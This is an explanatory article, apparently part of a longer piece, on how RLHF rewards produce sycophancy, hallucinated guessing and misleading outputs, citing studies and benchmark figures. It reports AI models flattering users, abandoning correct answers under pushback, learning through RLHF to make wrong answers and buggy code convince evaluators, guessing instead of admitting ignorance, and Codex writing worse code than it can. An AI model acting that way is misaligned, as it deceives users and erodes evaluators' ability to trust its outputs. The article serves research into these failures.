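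It also matters who votes. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. On the benchmark RewardBench, it scored 84.4% with StackExchange data, 77.0% with Reddit data and 69.0% with Quora data. Training only on votes from StackExchange's mathematics board gave 83.3%, although most of the benchmark doesn't involve mathematics. Perhaps people who vote on technical answers pay more attention to correctness.

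Better data can also make up for a smaller model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs and curated 26 million of them, using human checks and AI judges that followed human guidance. A 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the curated pairs had a higher average score across seven benchmarks than the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Benchmark scores only loosely predict the quality of the trained policy, so the advantage in RLHF may be smaller.

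Researchers can also get more information from each comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement among raters as a sign of how strongly people preferred one response. On RewardBench, its reward model matched a standard one while using about 30% fewer pairs. This recovers some of the information about preference strength that Christiano had complained was lost. Using the time raters took to answer did not help.

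In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the need for human labels by first training reward models to tell whether the same language model had written two responses. They then used human rankings to teach the reward models which differences mattered. Their 7-billion-parameter model beat the largest WorldPM model by 5.8 percentage points on average. But it scores a response by comparing it with a reference answer, which ordinary reward models don't have, so part of its advantage may come from that answer. The researchers also still needed people, or another strong model, to decide what counted as a good reference.

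With some methods, extra data soon stops helping. *CDRRM* (2026) trained one model to write rubrics and another to judge responses with them. The judge improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples and then leveled off, even with 20,000. *CDRRM* attributes this to the explicit rubrics, which it says make judging easier to learn. The judge can still make errors after it levels off, since it may have learned all it can from the labels and rubrics, including their mistakes.

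### Errors that feedback removes and errors it repeats

Selecting by the reward model's score captured 71% of the possible gain in the earlier example, where the model's error varied as much as true quality. If all of that error came from having too few comparisons, a hundred times more data could cut the error's variance to a hundredth and raise the share to 99.5%. If all of it came from tastes the raters had in common, more data would leave the share at 71%. With half from each source, the share would rise to about 82% at most, however much data the developer collected.

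More comparisons of the same kind and new comparisons of the current policy's responses also correct different errors.

| Cause of the reward error | More comparisons of the same kind | New comparisons of the current policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance error from a small sample | Shrinks, with diminishing returns | Shrinks fastest on responses the policy now writes |
| Policy writes responses unlike those compared | Little change | Shrinks if raters recognize what is wrong |
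| Length or style usually accompanies correctness in the data | Persists if the two rarely come apart | Shrinks once the policy writes long wrong answers and raters reject them |
| Reward model too small to learn the distinction | Persists | Mostly persists |
| Taste or misconception that raters share | Persists | Persists, and the policy may exaggerate it |

Errors from the second and third causes can be described either as a wrong reward or as insufficient feedback. They meet the strict definition of a bad reward because collecting more comparisons in the same way would not fix them. But, as Greenblatt argued, new feedback can fix them without any change in the raters or their instructions.

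The explanations still differ when raters prefer the wrong response. Gleave expected that nearly unlimited high-quality data would make models such as GPT-4 and Claude much better aligned, but was unsure whether unlimited data of the existing quality would.

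## Whether people reward the failure: flattery and persuasive wrong answers

If raters prefer the wrong response, a stronger policy will learn to write it more reliably, and more comparisons of the same kind will only confirm the preference. Sycophancy is a likely example, because people may like an answer better when it agrees with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument if the user claimed to like it. When users challenged correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

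### Truth against agreement

Sharma and colleagues then examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preference data from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and used a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these labels. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters preferred. But raters were also more likely to prefer truthful responses, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

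To test agreement against truth, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They compared a persuasive response that agreed with the user to two truthful ones, a brief correction and a fuller one that explained the mistake. Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing response above the brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the fuller correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also usually chose the fuller correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

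The 45% figure is more meaningful, because the brief corrections may have lost for lack of detail. Even that figure comes from unusually persuasive flattery. The researchers generated 4,096 agreeing responses to each prompt and used a similar reward model to pick the best.

Optimizing against the reward model had mixed effects on flattery. Best-of-n selection with up to 32 responses made the policy less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat mistakes about a poem's author and to give biased feedback. The two experiments used different starting models and prompts, so the reward model alone does not determine whether flattery increases or decreases.

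Two further results suggest that the reward was at fault on the hardest misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues told a policy to flatter, sampled 4,096 responses to each prompt and used the reward model to choose among them. It chose a flattering response for about 75% of these misconceptions. A perfect judge would have had to accept one for only about 25%, so when the reward model chose flattery, the policy had usually written a truthful response too. The reward model also made better choices when the researchers placed a request for truthful answers before the conversation it was scoring. This required no new comparisons or larger model, so the reward model must already have had some ability to recognize the truth that its ordinary scores didn't reflect.

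### Approval without accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a policy of the same size wrote programs to solve difficult problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, without knowing whether the policy had produced it before or after RLHF.

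The researchers trained the question-answering policy with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses to prompts the users write. For programming, the researchers rewarded programs that passed a problem's two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

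| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on problems that the policy got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in the mix of problems cannot explain the increase. Real accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases.

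Approval can rise without any gain in accuracy because

approval = a·t + (1 − a)·f

where a is the share of outputs that are correct, t is the share of correct outputs that evaluators accept and f is the false-positive rate. Suppose a is 50% and t is 70%. If f rises from 45% to 70%, approval rises from 57.5% to 70%, though the policy is right no more often than before.

The policy trained on evaluators' approval learned to make wrong answers look right. It won more approval, which a policy too weak to learn what evaluators wanted would not have done. Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness, and these became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. So the policies had been capable of improving at the task, but rewarding approval had not led them to do so.

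The evaluators' comments help explain how the policies misled them. Before RLHF, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterward, they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. Programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. One wrong program written after RLHF passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The policy's wrong program for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

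### Whether the evaluators were unusually weak

A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators had three, so they could only search it for support and otherwise had to trust the argument. After one kind of training, they did worse than if they had guessed between the two answers. More time would probably have reduced these errors, so the exact false-positive rates are weak evidence of how experts who took longer would do.

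But the time limit applied to the evaluators who measured the result. One of the rewards came from judgments of similar arguments in an earlier study, which told its raters to do their best and gave them as long as they needed. Training on those judgments raised the false-positive rate by 24 points, about as much as training on Chatbot Arena votes. Giving raters enough time therefore did not prevent the problem, although the policy may have been exploiting errors in the reward model that the raters would not have made.

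The evaluators were also at least as capable as many people who supply preference data. The question-answering group were experienced readers and native English speakers, and they earned twice as much for a correct judgment as for a wrong one. According to Wen and colleagues, anonymous users who rate models online often spend about a minute on each comparison. WebGPT's contractors spent ten minutes. The programmers spent slightly longer evaluating programs the model wrote after RLHF than those it wrote before (558 seconds against 540), but still made more mistakes in judging them.

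The size of the policies is a bigger limitation. Training may improve a 7-billion-parameter model's arguments more easily than its answers. A stronger model could solve more of these problems, so misleading evaluators would raise its reward less, at least until the tasks became hard for it too. Wen and colleagues did not vary the ability of either the policy or the evaluators.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

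On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It described the training in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

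OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

A small change in weights can have this effect even if no individual signal changes. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest response 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering response 2 points higher. If user feedback has a weight of 20%, the honest response leads by 0.4 points overall. At 40%, the flattering response leads by 0.2. Near the weight at which the two responses tie, even a tiny change would be enough, as Xu's result on near-ties implies.

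OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. The trial could not have caught the problem, because it measured quality by user approval, and so did the new reward signal. Wen and colleagues' evaluators would have made the same mistake if nobody had known the right answers.

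The evidence supports blaming the training changes as a group more strongly than blaming user feedback in particular. GPT-4o became more sycophantic in a single update, and it is hard to see how a sudden loss of ability could have caused that. But besides adding the thumbs-up signal, the update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and restoring the old version reversed all the changes at once. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal, or gives a rate of sycophancy before and after the update.

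### Flattery before preference training

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that earlier training had contributed. Perhaps models learn flattery from human writing, and preference training merely fails to remove it.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, make the strongest case that sycophancy mostly arises before preference training. They tested the open models SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. Three benchmarks measured how often the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions and flattered people who asked for advice. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score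 in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine, the average change was about 0.3 points.

There were 7 to 43 times as many demonstrations as preference examples. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy in each of the three models and measured how strongly the training data triggered it. In all three models, the four datasets that triggered it most strongly were demonstrations.

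Human preferences could still be partly responsible for the habit. Other AI models wrote many of the demonstrations, and those models had themselves been through preference training. They could have learned the habit from a reward and passed it on, but Yang and colleagues had no way to trace this. If a better reward would have removed the habit, then by Ngo's standard the reward is also partly responsible for its survival.

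The word "sycophancy" may also cover two habits with different origins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. In one test, a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. Every pretrained model shifted toward B, and shifted more when the opinion came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. In the other test, the user objected after the model answered. The pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, but after further training every model gave them up more often. When the objection named another option, post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had first answered correctly.

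Yao and colleagues explain part of the earlier disagreement by separating how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. The answer changes only if

push ≥ lead

where the lead is the log-odds of the model's answer over the suggested one, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. Suppose a pretrained model has a lead of 1 and a suggestion pushes it by 1.2, so it switches. After further training its lead is 5 and the same suggestion pushes it by 3. The model now keeps its answer and appears more independent, although the user's opinion moved it more than twice as far.

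Even the second habit does not always come from preference training. In Tülu 3, it was strongest after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and preference training weakened it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage.

### How optimization amplifies an existing habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training turns an occasional habit into a common one. Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting policy's responses that agree with it. Under the exact solution to the penalized objective, that share changes by

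p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones, and Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. The factor p · (1 − p) means that a policy that never agrees with the false belief will not start to. Pretraining or demonstrations have to supply the habit before a reward can amplify it, so evidence that flattery appears early is compatible with the reward making it worse.

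The direction of the change depends on the sign of m₁ − m₀, which can flip as optimization gets stronger. Suppose the policy agrees 30% of the time. Every correcting response scores 0, while 90% of agreeing responses score −0.5 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, score 2. Agreeing responses average −0.25, so the reward seems to discourage flattery. With a strong penalty (β = 2), agreement falls slightly, to 29.4%. With a weaker one (β = 0.5), it rises to 71% because the charming responses become much more common, which a developer who compares only average scores will miss.

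When optimization is weak, the average scores decide whether flattery increases or decreases, and Shapira and colleagues trace those scores to the raters. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, flattery increases when the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one is positive. This average can be negative even when raters favor agreement in most pairs. If they favor it 60–40 in nine pairs out of ten but reject it 99–1 in the tenth, the average log-odds is about −0.09, so light training reduces flattery. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more data of this kind would not change the result.

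To measure how often real reward models favor agreement, the researchers had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of prompts with false suggestions. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n selection made flattery more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicted. These reward models were therefore not generally biased toward flattery, but more optimization made the policy worse on the large minority of prompts where they favored agreement.

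Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but have not tested, that raters are more biased when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they may hold the false belief it contains. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects ratings from people who wrote the prompt.

### How strongly raters prefer agreement

Agreement is often the right response, so a preference for it does not prove that raters reward flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used an AI judge that checked whether the user's claim was valid before deciding whether a response should have agreed with it. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

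| Preference data | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters had only a weak overall preference for agreement, and much of it was justified, so most people do not seem to want flattery in general. But in Chatbot Arena, raters strongly favored agreement with invalid claims about morality and relationships. In Community Alignment, which recruited people from five countries to record diverse values, raters slightly preferred responses that challenged such claims. Chatbot Arena's voters wrote their own prompts, which fits the suspicion about self-rating, though the datasets also differ in their raters, instructions and topics. Choosing different raters or changing their instructions may therefore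 help where collecting more of the same ratings would not.

Even when agreeing with the user is justified, a reward model may learn to favor agreement itself, just as it may learn to favor length. This can happen if most users in the data are right and developers don't add comparisons in which the user is mistaken.

### Preference training without any flattery in the data

Preference training can increase flattery even when nobody has preferred a flattering answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a user challenged a correct answer from OLMo 3, the model gave it up 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterward. The preference data contained no examples of a model wrongly giving in.

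The cause was mainly how OLMo 3's developers had made half of the data. For each prompt, they took the preferred response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B. No rater compared the two. The reward that best explains such labels is

r(x, y) = log( p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x) )

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the large and the tiny model would write response y to prompt x. This rewards anything the large model does more often, including things that none of the examples show. Qwen3-32B gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so the labels implied a reward of roughly log 22.5, or 3.1 points, for giving in.

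Blank and colleagues then reversed the labels, so that the tiny model's responses became the preferred ones. With the same starting policy and prompts, training on the original pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and training on the reversed pairs produced 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the log-ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained policy's rate. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, so the contrast between the two sets of responses mattered more than the content of either one.

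This is some of the clearest evidence that changing a preference signal can increase or nearly eliminate flattery in the same policy, but it does not show that people reward flattery. Someone reading the pairs would have seen nothing wrong, and removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had little effect.

It may also explain why Yang and colleagues found such inconsistent effects. Tülu 3's original preference data came from many models, and training on it slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses with ones from the same two Qwen models, Tülu 3's sycophancy rate more than doubled, so whether preference training increases sycophancy depends on how the training is done.

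The choice of test also matters. For the same stage of OLMo 3's training, Yang and colleagues found that the share of answers the model abandoned rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. Their challenges escalated from simple disagreement to arguments with citations, whereas Blank and colleagues used short challenges on questions that every model in the study had first answered correctly. The stronger pressure may have made the model give in so often before DPO that there was little room for an increase. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) counts five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature and criticizes researchers for not checking whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic.

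### Whether newer models flatter less

Greater capability has not reliably reduced flattery in open models. Blank and colleagues compared ten and found that larger and more capable models often gave in more. The three pretrained models in Yang and colleagues' study became more likely to echo users' opinions by the end of training. In OLMo 3, most of that increase came from the final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers. Even an accurate reward on one kind of task can therefore leave a model more agreeable on another. GPT-4 resisted users' wrong suggestions better than the other four assistants tested in 2023, but the five differed in training as well as ability.

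Developers can also reward a model for not flattering. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review of OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5, quotes the company as saying that it scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports significant advances in "minimizing sycophancy". The new reward is a plausible reason for the improvement, but GPT-5 was also more capable than GPT-4o and differed in many other ways.

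Bhattacharjee and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward in a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. An AI judge scored its responses using rubrics that either emphasized or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the policies trained with the emphasized values agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often. The researchers had picked values likely to encourage flattery, while values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. So the wording of a judge's instructions can make a model modestly more sycophantic.

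Shapira and colleagues derived a more direct correction, which subtracts a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is β · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the example where agreement rose to 71%, a penalty of 0.88 points would hold it at 30%. The correction depends on reliably detecting false beliefs and agreement with them, and a policy could learn to exploit a detector's mistakes just as it exploits a reward model's.

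Product features can make a model flatter users again after training. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Tests without user history may therefore overstate how much a newer model has improved for people who use it every day. To separate the effects of a better reward and a more capable model, a developer would have to train the same frontier model with and without the sycophancy score, then test both versions with and without a user's history.

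## Whether the failing model knows better

A model that writes response B, the wrong explanation of summer, may correctly state in another conversation that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January. If so, it already knew that fact when it wrote B, and teaching it more astronomy would not help. Here, a model "knows" a fact only in the sense that its output in some other setting reliably depends on it.

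A model that gives a false answer often does lack the fact. Even an excellent model, for example, may have no way of getting an obscure person's birthday right. The best response is then to admit ignorance, which only requires the model to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. Similarly, a model that cannot solve a programming task can say so instead of faking a result. Confident false answers and cheating therefore both raise the question of whether the model could tell that it should have admitted failure.

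### Errors that pretraining leaves behind

Hilton's account of made-up answers began with pretraining. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model will make some errors at that stage if it fits its training text well, even if every statement in the text is true.

Their proof compares writing a response with an easier task, judging whether a given response is valid. Half the test items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a response if it gives that response a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If this judge gets a share m of the items wrong, then

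error rate of the language model ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid responses. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted responses and the total that the training text gives them.

If the judge accepts an error, the model writes that error with a probability of at least 1/E. If the judge instead rejects valid statements that make up, say, 10% of the training text, the model must put 10% of its own probability, give or take the gap δ, on responses below the threshold. Valid responses can take up at most V/E of that, so the rest goes to errors.

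For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Pretraining also keeps δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling some of its probabilities. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore state many false ones.

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many errors to expect. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) should get at least about 20% wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations seen only once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. The exact theorem subtracts several corrections, which matter for small datasets. With δ = 0, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million training examples and about 19% for a billion.

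The theorem covers facts that follow no pattern. Other errors come from a weak model. When asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Still other errors come from false statements in the training text, which is probably where a model picks up the wrong explanation of summer. A popular misconception would not count as an error in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, because, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, a "fact" in that version is anything the source documents can contain.

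Even so, a finished model doesn't have to give false answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never make anything up if it answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be a poor model of ordinary text, but training after pretraining doesn't have to preserve a model's fit to ordinary text.

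Base models also seem to have some of the information needed to say when they don't know an answer. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, and afterward the match was worse. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Inconsistent answers like these are a usable sign of ignorance, though detecting the inconsistency takes several attempts.

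### When guessing pays

A model that can estimate its own confidence still needs a reason to act on it. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A model that is right with probability p expects to score

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

if it answers. The denominator is positive, so answering beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t.

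If t = 0, a model with a confidence of 0.3 scores 0.3 points on average by guessing, because wrong answers lose no points. If t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so guessing scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average and the model should abstain. The penalty is 3 points at t = 0.75 (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3) and 9 points at t = 0.9.

Suppose a model taking a 1,000-question exam knows 600 of the answers and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. With no penalty for wrong answers, it scores 720 on average if it guesses and 600 if it admits ignorance. With t = 0.5, its average score from guessing falls to 440, while admitting ignorance still earns 600.

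Most benchmarks for language models don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an admission of ignorance may score below a fair answer with made-up details. Kalai and colleagues conclude that developers who optimize for such benchmarks train their models to always respond as if taking an exam, guessing when they are unsure.

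On this account, the fault lies in what developers reward, and a policy trained harder on the same scores would guess more. But a survey of benchmarks shows only what the benchmarks favor, and developers rarely disclose their training rewards. Kalai and colleagues also did not train a model under two grading rules to see whether the penalty changed its behavior. The argument applies most directly to reinforcement learning with automated checks, where giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else sets t at 0 during training itself.

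Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and to state the confidence threshold t in the instructions. A single model can then do best under every penalty by answering only when its confidence exceeds t. No model can do this when the penalty is hidden, because harsher penalties favor more cautious models.

### The size of the reward

In RLHF, the penalty for a wrong answer comes from the reward model, and Christiano's 2022 remark about comparisons explains why it may be badly set. Let the reward be a for a correct answer, b for an admission of ignorance and c for a wrong answer. A policy that maximizes its average reward answers when

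p > (b − c)/(a − c)

If raters prefer correct answers to admissions of ignorance, and admissions to wrong answers, then a > b > c. This ranking puts the threshold between 0 and 1 but doesn't determine where. A model that guesses at 1% confidence and one that declines to answer at 99% could both be following it.

The Bradley–Terry model assigns sizes to the gaps, but it estimates them from how often raters disagree. Suppose raters prefer a correct answer to an admission of not knowing 95% of the time, and prefer the admission to a wrong answer 95% of the time. Both gaps are then log 19, or 2.94 points, so the policy will guess when its probability of being correct is above 0.5. If raters find admissions unhelpful and prefer them to wrong answers only 60% of the time, the second gap shrinks to 0.41 points and the threshold falls to 0.12. The policy will then guess even when it assigns a probability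 of 7/8 to being wrong.

The score does not account for the harm a wrong answer does. An invented drug dose and an invented birthday earn the same score if raters reject them equally often. Perfectly consistent raters would not solve this, because if they never chose a wrong answer, the best-fitting gap between the scores of right and wrong answers would be infinite. The gap used to train the policy would then depend on when the developer stopped training the reward model.

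More comparisons of the same kind would make the 95% and 60% figures more precise but leave the threshold at 0.12. To change it, developers would have to ask raters how bad each answer is or set the penalty themselves. Christiano expected developers to fix the problem, perhaps in ad hoc ways at first.

### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis built a benchmark, AA-Omniscience, that does penalize guessing. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts one, and an admission of ignorance scores zero, which is the rule above with t = 0.5.

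Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator of this share is the number of questions the model failed to get right, so it differs between models. The questions all have answers, so the share does not measure how often a model guesses at unanswerable ones.

The table shows the rate alongside accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. The figures come from the benchmark's own page and two Artificial Analysis publications, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Values marked "about" are calculated from the others. The last column shows what the same answers would have scored with 9 points deducted for each mistake.

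| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 46 | about 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 54 | about 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 48 | about −91 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 67 | about −29 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Second to Fable 5.2 | 59% | – | – |

The two Google models had the lowest accuracy and by far the lowest hallucination rates. Claude Fable 5.2 was so much more accurate that it still had the best score at t = 0.5. At t = 0.9, Argon comes first, although it is the least accurate of the four models with full figures. However, the models were not tested under that harsher penalty and might have abstained more often if they had been.

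A high hallucination rate does not prove that a model ignored its own doubts. A model with 60% confidence on every question should answer all of them at t = 0.5, and it will be wrong on 40%. Its hallucination rate is then 100%, because it gave a wrong answer to every question it failed to get right, even though it followed the rule perfectly. A model that refuses to answer anything has a rate of zero. The third-lowest rate on the benchmark's page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a small model. A model therefore does not need to be strong to abstain, and a low rate means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

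Better evidence that models can tell when they are guessing comes from two successive Google models. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, the hallucination rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro was 38 percentage points lower than that of Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis recorded almost the same accuracy for both, 55% for the newer model and 56% for the older one. For every 100 questions, the newer model gave about 16 fewer wrong answers and only one fewer correct answer. If the older model had simply withheld answers at random, removing 16 wrong answers would have removed at least 20 correct ones too. Either the newer model could tell its guesses from its knowledge, or it had learned enough new facts to make up for the correct answers it withheld, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

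More capable models have not reliably guessed less. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that when OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after a week, accuracy rose by 8 points and the guessing rate fell from 60% to 54%. But on the newer version of the test, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra.

Two models can also reach the same score by opposite habits. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives results on the older version of the test, where Argon scored 42 and GPT-6 Astra 43. Argon had 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate, while Astra had 63% and 51%. (Argon's rate fell to 4% on the newer version because the questions changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed easy and public questions and revised ambiguous ones, so rates from the two versions are not comparable.)

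These differences suggest that laboratories train their models to treat doubt differently, but they do not prove it, because the models differ in size and training data as well as in their rewards. A very accurate model fails only on the hardest questions, and it may be firmly mistaken about some of those, in which case it did not know better. Settings also affect the rate. Carbon's was 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort, with no change in training.

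The ranking of laboratories also depends on the test. On the exam by Kelly and colleagues, Anthropic's models expressed doubt in their wrong answers more often than Google's did, but on AA-Omniscience, Google's models declined to answer far more often than Anthropic's. When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced a hallucination rate of 4.2%, later corrected to 2%, according to Fortune (2026). Both figures are far below the 50% that Artificial Analysis reported, presumably because the questions and the definition of hallucination were different.

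A developer could determine whether a weak model or a bad reward causes hallucinations by training the same starting policy several times, with the same facts but a different penalty for wrong answers each time. If the hallucination rate changed with the penalty while accuracy on known facts held steady, the reward would be the cause.

### Codex and the buggy examples

A model that gives a wrong birthday may be making an honest mistake. A model more clearly "knows better" when it can do the task properly and doesn't. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) based a definition of misalignment on this idea in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. They call a model misaligned if it produces one output when the user would prefer another, even though it can produce the preferred output and can tell when the user wants it and when they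 don't.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" reports that Codex wrote worse code when the code examples before a programming problem contained subtle bugs, such as a loop that stopped one step early, than when the examples were correct. Adding an instruction to write correct code did not close the gap, which was wider for larger versions of Codex.

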